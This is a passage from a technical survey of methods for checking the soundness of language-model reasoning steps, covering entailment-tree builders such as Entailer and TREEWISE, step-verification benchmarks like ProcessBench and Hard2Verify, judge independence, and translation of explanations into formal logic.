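Suppose that this hypothesis is itself a premise in a larger proof. If the model's direct belief in it is 0.95, Entailer keeps the proof and passes 0.983 up the tree. If the direct belief is 0.99, Entailer drops the proof and simply states that a paperclip is made of metal. (It always keeps at least one step for the answer itself, since otherwise there would be no explanation.)

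With a weak step score of 0.6, the proof score falls to 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ 0.591. Every score is still above 0.5, so the premises pass the filter, but a direct belief of 0.95 is now well above the proof score. With a step score of 0.4, Entailer would discard the premises no matter how high their truth scores were.

### Belief, truth and the product of scores

The main weakness of this design is that the same model writes and checks the premises, so the same error may lead it both to write a false premise and to approve it. Tafjord and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Entailer explains that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. If the model rates "copper is magnetic" as true, its check will not catch the error. Entailer also stops looking for support once it reaches a statement that it rates as true with high confidence, which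 makes the problem worse.

Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the model's direct belief favored the right answer. False beliefs, such as that a shortage of water forces plants to grow closer together, caused 33 percent of these failures, and faulty questions caused 20 percent. The other 47 percent were reasoning errors that passed the step check. For example, one explanation was that new leaves begin to grow in the fall because old leaves fall then and new leaves begin to grow.

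Multiplying the scores also assumes that the possible errors are independent. Without that assumption, even if each score is an accurate probability, the probability that the whole step is sound could be anywhere from 1 minus the sum of the error probabilities up to the lowest score. For the paperclip, this range is 0.983 to 0.990, so the assumption hardly matters. For three scores of 0.8, however, the product is 0.512 and the range is 0.4 to 0.8, so whether such a proof should beat a direct belief of 0.6 depends on how the errors are related.

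Entailer compares a proof score, which estimates whether the proof is sound, with a direct belief, which estimates whether the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis can be true even if a particular proof of it fails, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would never be more confident in the proof than in the hypothesis. Language models are not that consistent, and Entailer uses this inconsistency. For example, its model gave an uncertain score to the claim that a suit of armor conducts electricity, but high scores to the claims that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity.

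### Entailer's accuracy and user study

Tafjord and colleagues compared Entailer's answers with those that the same model gave by direct belief alone, and found no significant difference in accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that require some common knowledge, both methods were right 75.2 percent of the time. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, Entailer scored 75.4 percent and direct belief 74.1 percent. Building proofs took much longer, at about six minutes per four-option question for proofs up to three steps deep.

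In the user study, six people compared Entailer's explanations for 100 questions with those of Macaw, an earlier question-answering system. They did not know that the explanations came from different systems. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70 percent of Entailer's explanations and 34 percent of Macaw's. They rated about 90 percent of Entailer's premises correct and only one definitely incorrect. They preferred Entailer's explanation 57 percent of the time and Macaw's 23 percent.

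To explain why "glucose" answers the question of what plants need light for, Macaw stated twice that a plant requires sunlight for photosynthesis. Entailer stated that plants require light for photosynthesis and added the missing link, that photosynthesis produces glucose.

But Entailer also generated an explanation that plants are the source of tomatoes because plants are the source of food and tomatoes are a kind of food. The other options were turkeys, cows and chickens, and the same argument would support chickens equally well. The filter did not catch this fault, which the Grand Canyon explanation also has.

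The study covered only one-step explanations of correct answers, so the 70 percent figure does not apply to longer proofs or to wrong answers. The participants also worked at the institute that built both systems. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, because Macaw differs from Entailer in other ways. Tafjord and colleagues left out a version of Entailer without the filter because they considered it certain to be worse. They say they confirmed this by inspecting some examples, but they give no figures.

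### Constrained steps, separate verifiers and trusted facts

Three other systems from 2022 change different parts of this process. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, limit the kinds of step that a model can attempt:

- Substitution replaces a general term with a specific one. If the mass of a planet causes the pull of gravity on it, the mass of Earth causes the pull of gravity on Earth.
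- Conjunction combines the details of two statements.
- If-then reasoning applies a rule. If whatever something requires is important to it, and star formation requires nuclear fusion, then nuclear fusion is important to star formation.

These types cover more than 90 percent of the steps in EntailmentBank. METGEN can work forward from the facts or backward from the hypothesis, and a separate model, the controller, decides which steps to try and which results to keep. When Hong and colleagues replaced the controller with a simple rule based on sentence similarity, the share of perfect trees in the second EntailmentBank task fell from 28.0 to 3.2 percent.

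Three students judged 100 steps from METGEN and 100 from a version of EntailmentWriter of similar size. They found 70 percent of METGEN's steps valid, compared with 38 percent of EntailmentWriter's. A premise was missing in 2 percent of METGEN's steps and 17 percent of EntailmentWriter's. METGEN's model is trained on specific patterns of reasoning, but the system does not check that each new sentence follows them, so 30 percent of its steps were still faulty.

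*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) describes NLProofS, a system that uses a separate verifier so that the same model does not both write and check every step. The verifier was trained on valid steps from EntailmentBank and on invalid ones that a program made by removing a premise, swapping in an irrelevant one or copying a premise as the conclusion. The separation is only partial, because NLProofS averages the verifier's score with the score from the model that wrote the step. A whole proof's score is the lowest of its step scores, not their product, so an extra step lowers it only if that step scores below all the others.

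In one example, the hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that each phase recurs after 28 days. EntailmentWriter's conclusion was that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2. No premise mentions June, so the model must have worked backward from the hypothesis. The conclusion from NLProofS was only that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one.

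Yang and colleagues judged 100 steps from each of three systems. They considered 43 percent valid for EntailmentWriter, 65 percent for NLProofS without the verifier-guided search, and 77 percent for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came with the switch to writing one step at a time, before the verifier was added. With only 100 steps per system, the 12-point gain from adding the search could be partly due to chance.

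The verifier mattered much more on RuleTaker, a set of simple artificial problems in which some hypotheses are false. NLProofS classified 99.3 percent of the hypotheses correctly, but only 67.0 percent without the verifier's score. The smaller effect on EntailmentBank is consistent with that dataset having no false hypotheses to reject.

A verifier is also limited to the steps the model generates. On EntailmentBank's second task, Yang and colleagues raised the share of perfect trees by 29.2 points by adding the correct steps to the model's candidates. Giving correct steps the highest possible score whenever they appeared among the model's own candidates raised it by only 0.8 points.

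NELLIE (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) addresses the problem of false beliefs by breaking down a hypothesis until every starting premise follows from the question or from a collection of about 9,000 human-written science facts. If it cannot do this for any answer, it gives none. It answered 71.4 percent of EntailmentBank questions correctly, compared with 73.2 percent for Entailer, whose model is almost four times as large. A version of Entailer the same size as NELLIE scored 48.7 percent.

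However, an explanation can start from true facts and still contain invalid steps. NELLIE inferred that planting a tree harms an ecosystem from the premises that planting trees is a human activity and that human activity can have a negative effect. It also used the fact that seeing requires light to support the claim that cutting wood with a saw requires light, apparently because "saw" is also the past tense of "see".

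Those errors come from wrong answers, but Weir, Clark and Van Durme also inspected 50 trees for right answers and found 39 fully acceptable. The other 11 (22 percent) were flawed, most of them by one incomplete step, even though NELLIE filtered every step and accepted only trusted facts. Strictness also has a drawback, since NELLIE's most common failure on the questions it got wrong was finding no proof of the correct answer.

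### A filter trained on GPT-4's judgments

The candidate steps in RDTE came from TREEWISE, a successor to NELLIE that can use Wikipedia as its source of facts. For each hypothesis, TREEWISE first checks whether a retrieved passage entails it. If not, it writes inferences from the passages and uses them to generate about 40 sets of premises. It removes duplicates, filters out bad steps and repeats the process for the remaining premises.

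The filter has to be good, because human graders passed only 27 percent of the candidate steps. GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to check hundreds of steps per question, so Weir and colleagues had it label about 24,000 steps each for school science questions and HotpotQA, using the instructions for human graders. They then trained ChatGPT and RoBERTa, a much smaller model that only classifies text, to reproduce GPT-4's judgments.

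The table compares these filters with the human labels. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are good, and recall is the share of good steps the filter accepts. All figures are percentages.

| Filter | Science: precision | Science: recall | Science: F₀.₅ | HotpotQA: precision | HotpotQA: recall | HotpotQA: F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's labels | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
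| ChatGPT trained on GPT-4's labels | 46 | 58 | 48 | 52 | 49 | 51 |
| GPT-4 with instructions and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 49 | 74 | 53 |
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 59 | 57 | 58 | 47 | 60 | 49 |
| Entailer's model | 45 | 68 | 48 | 33 | 90 | 38 |
| NELLIE's RoBERTa filter | 33 | 76 | 37 | 32 | 95 | 36 |

F₀.₅ combines precision P and recall R but gives more weight to precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

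Weir and colleagues gave precision more weight than recall because accepting a bad step wastes search time and can ruin a tree, while the system can often replace a good step that it rejects. This choice affects the ranking. With equal weights, GPT-4 prompted with examples would score 68 on science and 59 on HotpotQA, ahead of RoBERTa's 62 and 56. Under either weighting, RoBERTa beats GPT-4 prompted with instructions only, which supplied RoBERTa's training labels.

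The older filters did little better than accepting every step, which would give a precision of about 27 percent across both sets of questions. Even with RoBERTa, nearly a third of the accepted science steps were bad. If RoBERTa's errors were independent and this precision held for every step, only about 31 percent of three-step trees would have no bad steps. The final trees may be better than this because TREEWISE selects those with the highest scores.

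Weir and colleagues ran TREEWISE with filters trained on GPT-4's labels and with ordinary filters to compare their effects on answers and explanations. GPT-4 then graded each step in the resulting trees, and each tree's score was its lowest grade.

| Questions and source of facts | Right answers (percent), ordinary filters | Right answers (percent), trained filters | Tree score, ordinary filters | Tree score, trained filters |
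|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, collection of science facts | 72.8 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| Science, Wikipedia | 69.0 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 66.6 |

The gains in accuracy are modest, at about 22 more right answers out of 340 in the first row, 14 out of 340 in the second and 22 out of 419 in the third. But a simpler program that builds a tree one step at a time did worse on HotpotQA with the trained model, and its accuracy fell from 49.4 to 47.5 percent.

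The improvement in tree scores is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and graded the trees by the same criteria. A filter that imitates GPT-4 will tend to choose trees that GPT-4 rates highly, including those with faults that GPT-4 misses. This could happen often, since more than 40 percent of the steps that GPT-4 accepted in the table of filters did not meet the human standard. Human grades for the final trees would have avoided this problem.

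### Tree building and current models

Later work has used parts of these systems for other purposes. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024) treats a statement as grounded when an entailment tree shows that it follows from texts in a collection. *InteGround* (2025) asks a model for premises that would prove a hypothesis, to plan a search for evidence. For example, to support the claim that Leo's position in the sky changes over the year because the Earth revolves around the sun, one needs to know that Leo is a constellation and that constellations contain stars. *ARCHE* (2025) has models build reasoning trees from the introductions of scientific papers, and an automatic check sends faulty trees back for correction.

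*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of arguments for and against a claim. A language model compares the arguments in pairs to decide which are stronger, and the results pass up the tree to give a verdict. The system outperformed strong baselines at verifying claims. Looking for objections could expose faults that Entailer misses, since Entailer searches only for reasons in favor of each answer, but the comparisons still depend on a language model's judgment.

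Tree builders probably no longer have an advantage in accuracy, if they ever had one. Tafjord and colleagues noted in 2022 that PaLM, a much larger model, had reached 91.0 percent on OpenBookQA with worked examples, compared with Entailer's 75.2 percent without any. Weir and colleagues compared TREEWISE only with other tree builders, all using the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models are far more capable. No one appears to have published a comparison between an entailment-tree builder and the strongest models of 2026.

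The remaining advantage of trees is that they make explanations easier to check. *Bonsai* (2025) argues that chains of thought are generally less trustworthy than fully transparent methods, in which it includes entailment trees. In a tree from NELLIE or TREEWISE, a reader can trace each starting premise to a source and see exactly which premises each step uses. This makes errors easier to find but doesn't rule them out, since 11 of NELLIE's 50 right answers had flawed trees. A current model could also write its explanation as a tree with sources, or generate and filter the steps inside a system like TREEWISE. To show that step-by-step filtering still improves soundness, researchers would need people to grade steps produced with and without filtering by the same standard.

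## Tests of automatic judges on labelled steps

Entailer and TREEWISE check steps while building an explanation. A verifier can also check a finished explanation, such as an ordinary chatbot's answer. Researchers measure a verifier's reliability by running it on labelled steps and comparing its verdicts with the labels.

A verifier can miss a faulty step or raise a false alarm by flagging a good one. A missed error leaves the reader relying on bad reasoning, while a false alarm may take only the time needed to check it. When faults are rare, though, most flags can be false alarms. If 1 step in 100 is faulty and a verifier wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones, about ten of every eleven flags will be false even if it finds every fault.

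Because most steps are correct, accuracy alone can make a poor verifier look good. Suppose people have labeled 80 steps correct and 20 faulty, and a verifier gives these verdicts:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 76 | 4 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Faulty steps | 12 (missed errors) | 8 | 20 |

The verifier is right about 84 percent of the steps but misses more than half of the faulty ones. A verifier that passed everything would be right 80 percent of the time without finding a single fault. Researchers therefore often calculate a separate F1 score for each class from its precision P and recall R:

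F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For faulty steps, precision is 8/12, recall is 8/20 and F1 is 0.50. For correct steps, precision is 76/88, recall is 76/80 and F1 is 0.90. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.70. It gives both classes equal weight however many steps each contains, so a judge that marked every step correct would score only 0.44.

### Kinds of judge

An entailment classifier is a model trained to judge whether one text entails another. It receives the premises and a claim and returns a score from 0 to 1.

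ROSCOE and ReCEval, both from 2023, are sets of automatic metrics that score whole reasoning chains without needing a gold explanation. According to Jacovi and colleagues, ROSCOE treats both factual support and logical correctness as entailment questions, and also measures qualities such as grammar and informativeness. ReCEval scores informativeness and logical correctness. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) object in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* that such methods generally give one score per chain, making it hard to tell which step is wrong.

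The scores may also be too coarse to separate models. When Ling and colleagues applied ROSCOE to four models' solutions to grade-school math problems, all four scored between 0.81 and 0.83 for agreement with the source. The models may have been that similar, but there is no way to tell without human labels for those solutions.

A third option is to prompt a general language model to act as the judge, usually with instructions and sometimes with examples. It can also generate an explanation of any error it flags, rather than only a score.

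Process reward models are trained to score each step, so that developers can reward good steps during training rather than only right answers. Some learn from human labels, while others learn from labels estimated by having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Estimated labels are cheaper than human ones, but a false step can still lead to a right answer and so receive a good label.

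### The 2024 results on REVEAL

The table shows the macro-F1 scores of several verifiers that Jacovi and colleagues tested on REVEAL, which labels factual support and logic separately. T5 is the entailment classifier, FacTool is a fact-checking program built on GPT-3, and the others are prompted models.

| Verifier | Factual support | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
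| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| FacTool | 71.1 | not tested |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 |

All of these models are now old. The T5 classifier has 11 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Flan-PaLM, but it was the best at comparing a claim with a paragraph, a task close to the one it was trained for. It did much worse when it also had to distinguish a contradiction from a lack of support, scoring 55.0 to PaLM-2-L's 70.7.

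On logic, it scored barely above the 44 that a verifier would get by passing everything. It flagged too many steps, whereas the prompted models leaned toward passing them. Jacovi and colleagues report F1 scores above 85 for correct steps but only about 33 to 47 for faulty ones. PaLM-2-L must be an exception, since it could not have averaged 77.6 without scoring at least 55 on faulty steps. The prompts contained equal numbers of correct and faulty examples, so an imbalance there does not explain the bias.

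The prompted models also judged whole chains, either by giving one overall verdict or by judging each step separately and rejecting the chain if any step was faulty. Judging step by step raised PaLM-2-L's score from 61.9 to 76.4 and GPT-3's from 35.6 to 71.9.

Part of this gain may come from the fact that about 80 percent of the test chains were faulty, so a method that rejects more chains will usually be right. Rejecting every chain would have scored 44, higher than three of the four models scored with a single verdict. The same method could do harm where most explanations are sound. A verifier that wrongly flags 5 percent of good steps will reject about 40 percent of sound ten-step chains.

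### Finding each step's premises first

Too much context may contribute to the bias toward passing steps. Mukherjee and colleagues' method, PARC, shows the judge only the earlier steps that a given step relies on. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, so that removing any one of them would make verification impossible. The method has four stages:

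1. Ask a model which earlier steps each step depends on.
2. Show the model one step by itself and ask whether it contains a mathematical error.
3. Show it the step with its premises and ask whether they are consistent.
4. Follow the links between steps, and mark a step as a propagated error if it passed both checks but has a faulty premise.

In the algebra chain with the miscopied fraction, the last line, x = 5, depends only on the line 5x = 9x − 20. It passes both checks but inherits the error from that line. The judge's input for this check does not include both the original 2/5 and the miscopied 3/5, so the contradiction between them does not affect the result.

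The table gives the percentage of steps that two models classified correctly, in solutions to grade-school problems with wrong final answers.

| Model | What it sees | Correct steps | Faulty steps | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole chain so far | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | Whole chain so far | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
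| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

Both models found more errors but also raised more false alarms. The largest gain was on propagated errors, which PARC finds by following links rather than by asking the model to recognize them. So if the model misses the first error, the steps that depend on it can pass too.

The models that saw the whole chain had to choose among all the error types in one answer, while PARC asks separate questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing context. The labels came from OpenAI's o1-preview, and when two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they found problems with five of the error labels.

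### Natural errors in mathematics

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to math problems from grade school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first faulty step in each solution or judged that there was none. A verifier has to do the same. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that marks every solution correct scores zero.

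One problem asks for an integer n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then replaces cos 208° with cos(−28°) using the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), whose two sides have opposite signs. The next step replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, which is valid in itself, but the right answer is 152. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error, which avoids having to decide how to label later steps that depend on it.

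OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, compared with 71.5 for the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and 61.9 for GPT-4o. The existing process reward models scored between 26.6 and 42.1. Zheng and colleagues trained another on PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels, and it scored 56.5. They suspect that the existing models did poorly largely because their training labels were estimated, since right answers with faulty steps were common on hard problems. Experts found a faulty step in 3.5 percent of right-answer solutions to the grade-school problems and in 51.8 percent of those to Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

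*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that human-style supervision of steps still matters. On ProcessBench, its model trained on pseudo-labels scored very low, and the best result came from a model with additional large-scale step supervision.

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree, so ProcessBench omits many of the hardest cases to judge.

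### Planted errors

Labelling takes less work when researchers insert the errors themselves. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o modify correct math solutions to contain particular faults, such as contradictions, false statements made with confidence and missing conditions. In early 2025, the best overall score by a model was 68.8, from a Gemini 2 thinking model, compared with 83.8 for people.

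This overall score covers more than soundness, because it includes redundant steps, which do not make an explanation unsound. Missing conditions are more relevant to soundness, and the models were weak at finding them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best process reward model, scored 60.3 on missing conditions, compared with 81.6 for people.

In 2026, Ling and colleagues tested newer models on 600 PRMBench items, using different measures. The table gives their results when the models did not receive the correct answer.

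| Model | Steps classified correctly (percent) | First error identified (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82 | 58 |
| o4-mini | 81 | 66 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 79 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70 | 61 |

The first column makes the models look better than they are. In PRMBench as a whole, an average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty, so a verifier that passed every step would classify about 84 percent of them correctly. The second column shows that the models did find many of the errors. The models tested are small or inexpensive, so the results do not establish what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

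Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, all the models did better on solutions with errors planted by GPT-4o. On grade-school problems, for example, GPT-4o with PARC classified 86.7 percent of steps correctly when the errors were planted and 65.2 percent when they were natural. These averages include correct steps, which are easier to classify, so part of the difference could be because natural wrong solutions contain more faulty steps. Even so, a high score on planted errors is not good evidence that a verifier will find the errors models make on their own.

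One advantage of planting errors is that researchers know exactly where they are. *C2-Faith* (2026) inserts single errors into reasoning chains and compares judges' ability to detect that a chain contains an error with their ability to locate it.

### Long chains

Models trained to reason at length write much longer chains than those in REVEAL or ProcessBench. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench from 1,236 chains by QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per chain, and graduates in the relevant fields labeled the sections.

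The best verifier, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of only 40.8 for detecting faulty sections, averaged over the chains. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (28.4) and o1-preview (27.0) scored below GPT-4o (30.9). On ProcessBench, by contrast, the reasoning model o1-mini was far ahead. Scores for prompted judges fell as the chains grew longer. The judges were usually best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding bad strategies.

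One response is to shorten the chain before checking it. In Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, another model first summarizes the chain, keeping the steps that contribute to the answer and dropping abandoned attempts. The verifier then looks for the first error in the summary. During training, it receives a reward of −1 if it is wrong about whether the summary contains an error. Otherwise the reward is

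λ^|predicted position − true position|,

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.5, a correct location would earn 1 and one that was two steps off would earn 0.25.

Wu and colleagues also tested newer models on ProcessBench and on their own OPV-Bench, which has 2,200 solutions with expert labels. The table gives F1 scores for verifiers that did not receive the reference answer. In the "any error" columns, a verifier gets full credit for recognizing that a faulty solution contains an error, even if it points to the wrong step.

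| Verifier | ProcessBench, exact step | ProcessBench, any error | OPV-Bench, exact step | OPV-Bench, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.3 | 94.2 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 79.9 | 92.9 | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 79.3 | 94.1 | 64.7 | 73.6 |
| OPV-32B | 76.8 | 93.8 | 74.7 | 83.1 |

By late 2025, open models could usually tell whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error, but they were less reliable at locating it. These F1 scores come from a different formula than the one Zheng and colleagues used, so they are not comparable with o1-mini's 87.9. On OPV-Bench, the general models tended to pass faulty solutions, a bias also seen on REVEAL.

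OPV may lead on OPV-Bench partly because its training data came from the same annotation project. It also judges the summary, which could omit or silently correct a mistake in the original chain. The method is still useful for checking training data. In a widely used training set of only solutions with right answers, OPV flagged an estimated 7.0 percent as having flawed reasoning, close to the experts' assessment.

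Premise links can also help people check long chains. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe ReasonDiag, which uses PARC's method to build a tree of premises, looks up factual claims on the web and checks inferences with a logic solver. They labeled the 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 DeltaBench chains and compared ReasonDiag with two simpler prompts, using GPT-5 for all three.

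| Method | Precision (percent) | Recall (percent) | F1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 30.6 | 80.1 | 38.6 |
| Yes-or-no question about each sentence | 43.2 | 65.8 | 47.0 |
| Prompt adapted from DeltaBench | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

ReasonDiag found the most errors, but roughly seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. Some of these were by design, because it flags a factual claim whenever the sources conflict or it finds none. Chen and colleagues reason that checking a short list of flagged steps is easier than searching a whole chain for an error the program missed. The low score in the last row also shows how much a judge's performance can depend on its prompt, although the original prompt was meant for sections rather than sentences.

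*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. It uses Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. People labeled every step, and about 42 percent of the steps are faulty. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps it flags and the share of correct steps it passes.

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
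| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

One solution includes the claim that every root of r^k + r^(k−1) + … + r − k = 0 other than 1 has an absolute value below 1, and the rest of the argument depends on this claim. For k = 2, the left side factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root and the claim is false.

Opus 4.6 flagged only 62.5 percent of the faulty steps. Together with its overall score, this implies that it passed about 90 percent of the correct ones, so even a strong model of early 2026 leaned toward passing steps. GPT-5.4 was much more balanced. The scores depend only on which steps a judge flags, so a judge can get credit for a flag even if its stated reason is wrong.

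### Questions about the world

ProcessBench, PRMBench, OPV-Bench and Hard2Verify all use mathematics, where the problem, the earlier steps and standard results supply nearly all the premises. For most other questions, a verifier also needs a source for the facts. Even so, GPT-4-turbo scored lower on mathematics (37.6) than on physics, chemistry and biology (45.5) on DeltaBench. About 17 percent of the errors in the science chains were errors of knowledge, which a judge cannot detect by careful reading alone.

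In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) studied multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Their system makes the answering model write each step as a single relation between two things, such as a film and its director. A separate verifier checks whether the passages support both the things and the relation. If the passages don't, the verifier explains the problem and the model tries again before continuing.

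Kwon and colleagues trained the verifier, a version of Qwen3-8B, on 3,900 sound chains and 7,600 with planted errors. They then looked for mistakes the verifier kept making, such as confusing people with similar names, and added examples of those. They also removed questions that had no complete path of support in their passages, which made up 3 to 14 percent of the questions in each part of three standard datasets.

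Without a verifier, five open models answered correctly 76.7 percent of the time on average. When each model checked its own steps, average accuracy fell to 75.2 percent, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 80.7 to 75.1 percent. SAFE's separate verifier raised accuracy by 8.8 points over the strongest of these baselines.

This is evidence that checking steps helps models reach right answers, but answer accuracy is only an indirect measure of whether the verifier's verdicts are correct. The passages also always included the necessary evidence, whereas a verifier for a chatbot would have to find it. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, filtered the questions, supplied training material for the verifier and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect all three.

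### Judges that share the writer's errors

Entailer's main weakness is that the same model writes and checks the premises. Judges of finished explanations can have the same problem. If a judge makes many of the same factual errors as the model that wrote the explanation, its favorable verdict is weak evidence that the explanation is sound.

He and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were all worse at finding errors in their own reasoning chains than in one another's. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36 percent lower on its own. But the comparison uses different chains, and a strong model's remaining errors may be so subtle that any judge would miss them. A better test would give several judges the same chains and check whether each does worse than the others on the ones it wrote.

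The drop in accuracy when models checked their own steps in the SAFE experiment also suggests that judges do better on steps they did not write, but that comparison is confounded too. The separate verifier had been trained for the task, unlike the answering models. It was also a version of Qwen3-8B, one of the answering models, so its advantage may have come from training rather than independence. The REVEAL result is similarly ambiguous, because PaLM-2-L, the best judge of logic, was the only prompted judge that had written none of the chains but was also the newest.

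The snowballing experiment, however, suggests that a model can detect many of its own errors in a new conversation, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their own false claims that way. This is less likely to help with a false claim that the model accepts in every context.

Wang and colleagues' jury shows that copies of one model can also correct one another as judges. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b each list the faulty steps independently. Then either another model call merges the lists, or the copies discuss their disagreements under a moderator that cannot see the original chain. A single copy scored below Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the jury beat all three by up to 12 points, at 8 to 16 percent of the cost of Opus.

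If all the copies missed the same errors every time, comparing their lists would not help. If three judges each missed 37.5 percent of faulty steps, as Opus did, and their misses were independent, only about 5 percent would be missed by all three. But accepting every flag would also increase false alarms. If each judge independently flagged 10 percent of correct steps, at least one would flag about 27 percent of them. The jury therefore needs a second stage to settle disagreements, and some of its gain may come from that extra checking rather than from differences between the first lists.

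Judges from different developers may be more independent, but the evidence is indirect. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, compared the steps in 12 chains per question. They found that 28.5 percent of the steps were shared when the chains came from four models, and 36.9 percent when they came from one. These figures cover all steps, so they do not show how often the models share errors.

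On one of the tax questions, half of the chains reached the wrong answer. The best-supported argument for that answer miscalculated 28 percent of $33,217, but only two chains contained this mistake. Counting the chains that state each step would therefore expose it. The same count would make a false belief held by most of the models appear well supported.

The risk is greatest when the same judge both trains and tests a system. For example, GPT-4 labeled the training data for TREEWISE's filters and then graded TREEWISE's trees. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise calls a test circular if the final judge comes from the same family as the judge that supplied the training reward.

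## Translating explanations into formal logic

A judge that shares the errors of the model that wrote an explanation may approve a bad step because it seems plausible. Logic solvers avoid part of this problem because they use a fixed procedure to test whether the premises entail the conclusion, regardless of plausibility. But solvers need formulas, and explanations are written in ordinary sentences. Researchers usually use a language model to translate the sentences into formulas, a process called autoformalization.

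Most systems follow roughly the same procedure:

1. A language model translates the premises and the conclusion of a step into formulas.
2. If the formulas contain syntax errors, the model tries again.
3. A solver tests whether the premises entail the conclusion, often by refutation.
4. If the test fails, the system returns the failure to the model, which revises the translation, the premises or the step.

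If the model improves only the translation, the explanation is unchanged, but if it adds a premise or rewrites a step, it produces a different explanation, and passing on the second attempt is then little evidence that the original was sound.

### Repairing human-written explanations

Quan and colleagues applied this procedure to 300 human-written explanations from e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree. Their 2024 system, Explanation-Refiner, uses Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. In one example, a woman is playing the violin, and the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation, that a violin is an instrument, becomes

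∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x)),

or "for every x, if x is a violin, then x is an instrument". A language model also writes a short formal proof of the hypothesis, and Isabelle checks it.

If the proof fails, the system finds the first step that went wrong, removes facts that the proof doesn't need and gives the error message to the model, which then rewrites the explanation. The system repeats this up to ten times. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed when GPT-4 translated and rewrote them.

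| Dataset | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 36 | 84 |
| QASC | 12 | 55 |
| WorldTree | 2 | 37 |

Since syntax errors caused many of the initial failures, part of the increase probably comes from better formulas rather than better explanations. In another experiment, Llama 2 70B successfully refined 7 percent of the e-SNLI explanations when it did everything itself but 65 percent when GPT-4 did the translation, which suggests that the choice of translator matters a lot.

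Isabelle cannot check whether an added sentence is true or informative, so people checked the explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had refined. They found false statements only in QASC, in 2.27 percent of GPT-3.5's explanations and 1.82 percent of GPT-4's, which is consistent with one explanation out of 44 and one out of 55. One false statement was that all tetrapods have four limbs, although snakes are tetrapods.

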